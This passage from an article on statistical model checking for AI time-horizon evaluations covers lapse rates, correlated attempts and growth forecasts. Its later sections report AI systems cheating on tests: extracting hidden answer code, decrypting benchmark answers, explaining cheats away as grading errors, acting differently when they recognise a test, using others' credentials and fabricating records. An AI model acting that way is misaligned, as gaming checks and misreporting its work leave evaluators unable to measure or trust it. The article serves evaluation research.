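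The evaluator doesn't know about the 3%. She fits the logistic curve with nearly flat priors and gets a slope of about 0.75 and a midpoint of about 539 minutes. The 95% interval for the slope, 0.67 to 0.83, excludes the true value of 1, but she can't tell this from the posterior distribution.

She then simulates 400 attempts at each length from every posterior draw and computes two test quantities. One of them, the total number of failures, passes the check, as total scores do in an item response model. The data contain 477 failures, and the replicated totals centre on 477 with a standard deviation of about 23.

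The best-fitting curve does not pass the check on one-minute tasks. It predicts about 3.5 failures, but the system had 13, and fewer than one in 1,000 replicated data sets has that many or more. The table below compares the failures at each task length with the predictions of this curve and of a second curve that includes a lapse rate.

| Task length (minutes) | Observed failures | Predicted without a lapse rate | Predicted with a lapse rate |
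|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 3.5 | 12.8 |
| 15 | 22 | 25.4 | 22.5 |
| 60 | 51 | 64.4 | 50.6 |
| 240 | 131 | 141.0 | 131.0 |
| 960 | 260 | 242.7 | 260.1 |
| Total | 477 | 477.0 | 477.0 |

Without a lapse rate, the curve predicts too few failures on the shortest and longest tasks and too many in between, as an overly flat curve would. Repeating METR's experiment by counting all one-minute tasks as solved raises the slope to 0.89, lowers the 50% horizon from 539 to 500 minutes and raises the 80% horizon from 85 to 106 minutes. These changes are smaller than for Opus 4.6 but go in the same directions.

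### Adding a lapse rate

Psychologists who study perception have dealt with this problem for a long time. They fit S-shaped curves to how often people detect a faint light or sound, and people sometimes miss even an obvious one because they blinked or pressed the wrong button. Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016), in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*, advise against fixing the lapse rate at zero, citing earlier work which showed that this can severely bias the estimates of a curve's midpoint and width. Applied to task lengths, their remedy is

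p = (1 − λ) σ( β (log h − log t) )

where λ is the lapse rate. Their full formula also has a guess rate, for correct answers on items that are too hard. Some of METR's shortest tasks are multiple-choice questions with a 25% chance of guessing correctly, but Kwa and colleagues report that ignoring this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

With λ in the model, the evaluator estimates a lapse rate of 3.0%, a slope of 1.00 and a midpoint of 542 minutes. The lapse rate is rather uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1.4% to 4.7%. When she repeats the check, the model predicts 12.8 failures on one-minute tasks, which she should expect because she added λ to account for those failures. The improvement at 60 and 960 minutes is more encouraging because the same λ applies at every length and can't be adjusted to fit each one. The close match is guaranteed here because the data came from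 a curve of this form, and it might not appear with real data.

Failures on the easiest tasks are not enough to establish a lapse rate. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts errors as lapses only if they would persist however easy the stimulus became, since low sensitivity or too narrow a range of stimuli can also cause errors on the easiest stimuli tested. An early version of GPT-4 failed about 2% of METR's shortest tasks, which take people at most 30 seconds. But its horizon was only about four minutes, and a logistic curve with a slope of 1 would predict 4% failures on a ten-second task. Those failures therefore don't suggest a lapse rate, but the same percentage from a system with a 12-hour horizon would.

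The evaluator could test for lapses by adding one-second tasks, on which her original curve predicts about one failure in 2,500 attempts and the curve with a lapse rate predicts about one in 33. She should also read the transcripts of the 13 failed attempts, since a scoring script that rejects 3% of correct answers at random would produce the same data.

Leaving out the lapse rate changes the horizons. The true curve's 50% horizon is shorter than its midpoint of 540 minutes, because the system succeeds on only 48.5% of tasks of that length.

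| Horizon | Fitted curve without a lapse rate | True curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 539 minutes | 508 minutes |
| 80% | 85 minutes | 115 minutes |
| 90% | 29 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 1.2 minutes | None |

The 50% horizon is 6% too long, which hardly matters given the uncertainty in such estimates. The 80% horizon is about a quarter too short, so a company that wants 80% reliability would not give the system jobs of 90 to 115 minutes, even though it could do them reliably enough. The error in the 99% horizon is more dangerous because the true success rate never exceeds 97%, even on the shortest tasks. METR says it can't fit horizons at 99% reliability with its present suite. It estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored.

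In its March note, METR tries a fixed ceiling by multiplying the logistic probability by 0.995. METR chose this number loosely, from research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks between once in 100 and once in 200 attempts. The ceiling is too high for the invented system, because the refitted curve predicts only about four failures on one-minute tasks and so would also fail the check. The evaluator would do better to estimate λ, or at least to repeat the check after fixing its value.

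### When attempts at the same task are related

So far, we have assumed that all 400 attempts at each length are independent. But METR gives a system several attempts at each task, so suppose instead that the 400 attempts at one-minute tasks are eight attempts at each of 50 tasks. If one task needs a missing file, the system may fail all eight attempts, and these failures are little evidence of how it would do on the other 49 tasks.

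The beta-binomial model, which Luettgau and colleagues used for GAIA, allows for this. Here the beta distribution of the tasks' success rates has the value p on the curve as its mean. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the distribution in terms of the correlation ρ between two attempts at a task:

task's success rate ~ Beta( pφ, (1 − p)φ ), where φ = (1 − ρ)/ρ

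With n attempts, the variance of the number of successes is

n p(1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

At ρ = 0 this is the ordinary binomial variance, and at ρ = 1 all attempts at a task have the same result. The next table covers values of ρ in between, for a task with eight attempts and p = 0.5. Its last column gives the number of independent attempts that would estimate the average success rate equally precisely.

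| Correlation ρ | Chance that all eight attempts agree | Equivalent independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 4.7 |
| 0.74 | 67% | 1.3 |

METR set ρ to 0.1 in its beta-binomial fit, which also has the 0.995 ceiling. The higher value comes from coding problems, on which *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured a median correlation of about 0.74 across 14 systems. Those problems differed in difficulty and the calculation didn't adjust for length, so the correlation between repeated attempts at a METR task may well be lower once task length is accounted for. But 0.1 is probably too low. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the attempts in METR's data by system and task. If attempts were independent given the fitted curve, about 60% of the groups would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

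That comparison is nearly a posterior predictive check. It uses the same test quantity as the 20-task example, the number of tasks solved always or never. A full check would also include the uncertainty in the curve's parameters, but that uncertainty would hardly explain a gap of 23 percentage points.

Correlated attempts weaken the evidence for a lapse rate. If the evaluator keeps her first curve, which has no λ, but simulates the one-minute tasks with ρ = 0.74, about 6% of the simulated data sets have 13 or more failures. The failures cluster by task, so two bad tasks can produce all 13. She can no longer tell from the total number of failures whether the system lapses at random or a few tasks are broken.

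She can tell from how the failures are spread over the 50 tasks. Random lapses would scatter 13 failures over about 12 tasks, whereas two bad tasks might account for all 13, with eight failures on one and five on the other. The number of tasks with at least one failure is therefore a better test quantity than the total. She can compute it only if she kept the results for each task, because the five totals in the example contain no information about ρ.

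Ignoring the correlation also makes the error bars too small, which is partly why Schütt and colleagues recommend the beta-binomial model for perception experiments. Earlier methods used a goodness-of-fit test to detect overdispersion, and an analyst could only reject a data set that failed. With ρ in the model, the analyst can still estimate the curve and gets wider intervals. In the invented example, a correlation of 0.74 with eight attempts per task would make the standard error of the slope about two and a half times as large. METR computes its published intervals by resampling whole task families, then tasks, then attempts, and refitting the curve each time. These intervals avoid most of the problem because they don't come from the binomial model.

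Adding a beta-binomial term also improved the fit on other evaluations. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, added one to an item response model and fitted it to a mathematics benchmark and an agent benchmark. The fit improved markedly and the ranking of systems barely changed, but standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on finding known software vulnerabilities, the term improved the estimated log probability of left-out data by more than 100. Also letting the questions differ in discrimination gave no further improvement.

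The beta-binomial model doesn't distinguish whether attempts at a task agree because the task is hard for every system or because it suits some systems and not others. METR fits each system separately, so its version has to cover both possibilities with one parameter. Nguyen and Fithian fit 26 systems together, so they can give each task a difficulty shared by all the systems and use ρ only for the remaining agreement.

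The distinction changes what an 80% horizon means when tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, finds that the horizon for a task of average difficulty and the horizon for a randomly chosen task differ by roughly a factor of ten.

### METR's alternative curves

METR's March note compares the logistic curve with about ten others. The Cauchy curve approaches 0 and 1 much more slowly, so it gives failures on easy tasks a higher probability. A least-squares fit keeps the logistic curve but penalises squared errors, which limits the penalty for any one failure. Several flexible methods, such as local averages and splines (smooth curves joined from short pieces), assume no fixed shape. For Opus 4.6, the estimates from reasonable methods differ by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon.

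To compare the curves' accuracy, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the system's other results and predicted the missing ones. Leaving out whole families is sensible because tasks within a family can be nearly identical. The logistic curve with a common slope for all systems had the lowest squared error and the lowest log loss. The original logistic curve, the version with a 0.995 ceiling, the Weibull curve (borrowed from survival analysis) and one of the local methods came next and were about equally accurate.

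METR's explanation is that the noise added by fitting a separate slope for each system outweighs the benefit. The invented example illustrates the size of this noise. If attempts at a task have a correlation of 0.74, the 95% interval for the slope is roughly 0.55 to 0.95. With a 50% horizon of 539 minutes, the ends of this interval imply 80% horizons of 43 and 125 minutes. A common slope is much less noisy because it is estimated from every system's results. It is wrong for any system whose true slope differs from the rest, but the cross-validation suggests that this error harms predictions less than the noise from estimating each slope separately. METR also tried pulling each slope part of the way towards the average, and predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger.

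A common slope also prevents a few failures on easy tasks from flattening one system's curve. But it doesn't add the missing component, so if most systems lapse occasionally, the common slope will be too shallow and the model will still predict too few failures on the easiest tasks. An evaluator who prefers the common slope for its accuracy should repeat the one-minute check on each strong system.

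Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the result on METR's data, where the common slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 accuracy measures. They then kept the common slope and replaced log t with a flexible function of task length, a spline shared by all systems. METR had tried a separate spline for each system without improving on the common-slope logistic curve. The shared spline did better than that curve on all 12 measures, though many of the differences for individual systems were too uncertain to count as evidence by themselves.

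The spline also shows a second fault in the logistic curve. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, while outside that range difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of task length. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The evaluator could find this fault by comparing observed and simulated successes within narrow ranges of task length, but probably not by counting failures on the easiest tasks. The fault matters mainly for systems from the GPT-4 period, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the spline and the logistic curve nearly coincide.

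Errors in the human times can also make a curve too shallow. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, it uses experts' estimates, 80% of which fall within a factor of four. METR estimated the effect of these errors by adding further noise to the task lengths, recording how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to no noise. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6, with the unadjusted horizons calculated from METR's adjusted values and percentage changes.

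| Curve | 50% horizon | 50% horizon, adjusted for noise | 80% horizon | 80% horizon, adjusted for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic with 0.995 ceiling | 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 17 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Logistic with common slope | 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 8 min | 1 h 14 min |

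The adjustment brings the 50% horizons much closer together, which suggests that part of the gap between them came from how each curve responds to noise in the task lengths. METR warns against relying on the exact figures and can't rule out a true reduction for the logistic curve of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

However, noisy task lengths would not explain the failures in the invented example. Even if every one-minute task really took four minutes, a logistic curve with a slope of 1 and a midpoint of 540 minutes would predict only about three failures in 400 attempts, not 13. The evaluator would still need a lapse rate, or a fault in a few of the tasks, to explain the rest.

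## Deciding what to test after the checks pass

A fitted model that passes all its checks can still mislead an evaluator. Another model may reproduce the same data but make different predictions elsewhere. The records may omit a variable that matters, and no check on those records can find it. The system may also behave differently in conditions the evaluator hasn't sampled, such as real use if the system can recognise when it is being tested.

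### Four growth curves with almost the same score

METR measures how fast AI systems are improving in two steps. It estimates each system's time horizon from its logistic curve, then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons by release date, which assumes exponential growth. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss replaced both steps with one Bayesian item response model. In this model, a system's ability depends on its release date, and a task's difficulty depends on how long the task takes people and on a random amount added for each task.

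Moss tried four shapes for the growth in ability. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, with an estimated doubling time of 4.3 months. A quadratic curve accelerates, a power law can accelerate or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off. Their leave-one-out scores, which add up log probabilities over the whole data set, differed by at most about 6 points, and Moss judged all four to fit equally well. But the four shapes give different dates for when the 50% horizon will reach one month or 125 years. The table shows the average forecast for each date, with 95% intervals in brackets.

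| Growth in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Leave-one-out scores are a weak test of a growth curve. When the software predicts one result from all the others, other results from the same system already determine its ability fairly well, whichever curve the model uses. An evaluator who cares about forecasts should leave out all results from the most recent systems, fit each curve to the older systems, and simulate the results of the recent ones.

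Adding older data didn't separate the curves either. A METR staff member pointed out in the comments that the data go back to 2019 and guessed that the full record would favour the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law. Moss refitted the models to all the data, and the scores still differed by only about 3 points. The older systems also introduced a kink that is hard to fit with a single smooth trend. All four curves share this fault, so comparing their scores wouldn't reveal it, but checking the growth rates before and after the kink might.

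Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at some date. The posterior distribution for that date was almost the same as the prior, so the data contained practically no information about it. Comparing the posterior with the prior is an easy way to find out which of a model's predictions come from its assumptions.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss also claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. When tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean either the length at which a system has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty (the "typical" horizon) or the length at which it has an 80% chance of solving a randomly chosen task (the "marginal" horizon). The marginal horizon is shorter because success rates on easy tasks are already close to 100%, so easy tasks can't raise the average as much as hard tasks lower it. For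 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported about 15 minutes, while Moss's linear model gives a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes. Moss concludes that METR computed roughly the typical horizon, though a customer with a random task needs the marginal one.

The METR staff member objected that METR's method is closer to measuring the marginal horizon, because METR fits its curve to all attempts at all tasks of a given length and never estimates an average difficulty. Suppose a system solves half of the one-hour tasks 99% of the time and the other half 61% of the time. Its pooled success rate is 80%, so a curve that fits the pooled results well will give about 80% at one hour. Moss conceded that METR's method doesn't measure the typical horizon, but doubted that it measures the marginal one, since that requires averaging over task difficulties. METR's side seems to have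 the better argument, provided the logistic curve has roughly the right shape, because pooling the results averages over those difficulties.

Moss's and METR's estimates still differ. For one recent system, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's marginal horizon is about 5 minutes and METR's 80% horizon is 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR built another Bayesian model, whose marginal horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's. The statistician suspects that Moss's model overstates the variation in difficulty, because errors in the estimated human times look like differences in difficulty.

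An evaluator could test Moss's figure on existing data. If the marginal horizon is 5 minutes, the system should succeed in fewer than 80% of attempts at tasks that take people between 5 and 42 minutes. She would use Moss's model to simulate new tasks of those lengths, with redrawn difficulties, and compare the simulated success rate with the real one.

### Collecting data where the models disagree

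An evaluator who wants to choose between the growth curves mostly has to wait for new systems and prepare tasks long enough to measure them. One new system may not be enough to decide. A one-month horizon in June 2028 would fit both the linear and the quadratic forecast, though the same horizon in mid-2027 would count against the linear curve.

A researcher studying an existing system can create the conditions herself. Suppose an agent solves about 90% of short tasks and 40% of long ones. In the records, the long tasks also needed many software tools and the short ones needed few. Model A attributes the failures to length and model B attributes them to the number of tools. Both pass every check because length and the number of tools always changed together.

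Let p be model A's predicted success rate in some new condition and q model B's. If A is right, each attempt adds on average

D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

to the log of the odds in A's favour. It therefore takes about log(20)/D attempts to reach odds of 20 to 1. If B is right, p and q swap places, so the table gives a range where the two answers differ noticeably.

| Next tasks | Model A predicts | Model B predicts | Attempts needed |
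|---|---|---|---|
| Short, few tools | 92% | 90% | about 1,200 |
| Long, many tools | 40% | 42% | about 3,600 |
| Long, few tools | 40% | 90% | 4 to 6 |
| Short, many tools | 92% | 42% | 4 to 6 |

More data from the two original conditions would hardly help tell the models apart. Either new combination would separate them quickly, but short tasks are cheaper to run, so she should choose short tasks that need many tools. She should also use a different task for each attempt to keep the attempts independent. With real models, she would average each prediction over the posterior distribution. This often brings the predictions closer together in unfamiliar conditions, so she may need more attempts than the table suggests.

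Suppose she runs 30 such tasks and the agent solves 20. Model A predicts 27.6 successes and model B predicts 12.6. The result is about 60 times as likely under B as under A, but B produces 20 or more successes in only about 0.6% of simulations, and A produces 20 or fewer in less than 0.01%. Both models therefore fail the check. The observed success rate falls between the two predictions, which suggests that length and tools both matter.

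### Records that omit how the system succeeded

Testing new conditions helps little if the records omit the variable that would separate the explanations. Deistler and colleagues describe a simulator of a thrown ball that outputs only the distance. A distance of 13 metres could come from a low throw or a high one, but not from an angle in between. If the simulator also output the time in the air, the two throws would be easy to tell apart.

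In AI evaluation, a pass/fail score doesn't show how the system passed. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR counts it as cheating when a system exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any public system METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon measured for the system depends on how METR scores cheating attempts.

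| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Each treatment also measures something slightly different. Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard method, suits a customer who needs the work done properly, but it may understate what the system could have done honestly. Counting it as success measures how often the system gets past the scoring script. Discarding the cheating attempts overstates the system's ability if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps to explain the very wide interval.

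A fitted curve could pass its checks under all three treatments. Suppose a system attempts a task eight times, with two honest successes, three successful cheats and three failures. If the evaluator counts the cheats as successes and keeps only the scores, she records five passes out of eight. A system that solved the task honestly five times out of eight would leave the same record, so no check on the scores can distinguish the two systems.

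Cheating also occurs outside programming tasks. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, in which the system recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A correct answer obtained this way is weak evidence of the system's ability to search.

The system's own account of its work may not be enough either. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks where it could cheat. The automatic graders marked some attempts as cheating, and the system's explanations made these look like grading errors. But the numbers in its code differed from those it claimed to use. An evaluator who saved only the final explanation would probably have overruled the graders.

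She can avoid many of these problems by deciding what to save before the runs start.

| What to save | What it can reveal later |
|---|---|
| Transcripts, tool calls and submitted code | Cheating and inaccurate descriptions of the work |
| Separate codes for honest success, honest failure, cheating and broken environments | How much a result depends on the scoring |
| Exact prompt, tools, date and version of the system | Omitted conditions and retraining |
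| Order of attempts and any notes carried over | Memory between attempts |
| The system's reasoning, where available | What it took the test to be measuring |

With separate codes, she can fit a model that predicts each kind of outcome and compare simulated and observed cheating rates by task length or prompt. The prompt is a good variable to start with, because METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often systems cheat. She can still count only the cheating that is detected, since a cheating attempt that gets past both the scoring script and the reviewer is recorded as an honest success.

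### Systems that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If the system behaves differently in real use, checks against the evaluation data can't detect the difference, because every attempt in that data took place under test conditions. Holding out some of the tasks doesn't help, since those are test tasks too.

To measure the difference, an evaluator needs data from real use. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), published on 3 November, tested whether six systems respected warnings they came across during long tasks, and compared the results with similar situations in real use. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six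 did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Mentions of being tested appeared in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

Systems did not behave better when they thought they were being tested, apparently because they often misjudged the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task. These figures alone don't show cause and effect, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the systems that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, whereas telling them the right or wrong objective moved their success rates substantially in opposite directions. The missing component is therefore more likely to be the system's belief about what the test rewards than its belief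 that it is being tested. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

Evaluation awareness also seems to be increasing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's audits of its own systems. Using measurements of each network's internal activity, reviewers judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. On 12 November, cheema complained that readers can't correct the audit results because Anthropic doesn't report how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes a similar finding that OpenAI reported in November, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

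Reading a system's reasoning does not always reveal that it has recognised a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, points out that output monitoring misses awareness that a system acts on but never expresses. In September, Kumari reported in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its systems may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

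A single correction wouldn't work for all systems. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment from November in which ten mostly older language models received rules that conflicted with values such as sympathy. They followed the rules at different rates depending on whether the prompt suggested that someone might monitor their answers. The average gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models, and it also depended on which value the rule conflicted with.

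### Held-out checks on new conditions and versions

An evaluator can run a held-out check on a new condition, such as real use, to see whether her fitted model still works there. Suppose a system respects warnings in 92 of 200 test cases, so she fits a single success rate of about 46%, but the true rate in real use is 56%. If she checks 200 real cases, the p-value will fall below 0.05 about 69% of the time. With only 20 cases, that drops to about 15%. A pass on a small sample is weak evidence that the test predicts real use, although even 20 cases would usually reveal a gap of 37 points.

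An evaluator should choose new conditions that resemble the intended use. In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing internal deployment of a long-running agent after several incidents. It argued that tests should match the variety and length of real runs, and it built new tests from the failures it had observed. Improvements on these tests accompanied safer behaviour in use. Tests built from past incidents are less likely to expose new kinds of failure, so OpenAI also has other AI agents search for them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that these agents change the task or the environment, observe the response and adapt their next attempt. They have found systems using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records. Because the agents look for failures, the failure rate in their runs doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use. The evaluator can turn each finding into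 a new condition and measure how often the failure occurs there.

A new version of the system needs its own check, even if the old one passed. In one experiment, peralice added a line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts without the line and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the rates were 34% and 7%. An evaluator who had studied only Fable 5.1 could reasonably have left the line's effect out of her model, and her predictions for Fable 5.2 would then have been badly wrong. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the result tentative.

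Tests can also go out of date. OpenAI notes that a newer system may easily recognise an environment that seemed realistic to an older one. A system can recognise even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent responses. A held-out check on such a simulation can show that behaviour differs from the original test, but a pass may only mean that the system recognised both as tests. Test scores can still be useful for some decisions. In OpenAI's comparison, systems that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so their ranking could help someone choose between them even though the test's success rates were too low.

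Held-out checks don't cover conditions that the evaluator didn't sample, and they can easily miss rare failures in the conditions she did sample. If an agent harmfully deletes files in one run in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that 300 new runs will contain no such failure. Records of real use provide many more runs, but monitors may overlook some failures, and safeguards may block an action before anyone learns what the agent would have done. If a system behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, these records may be the only place she can find the difference.
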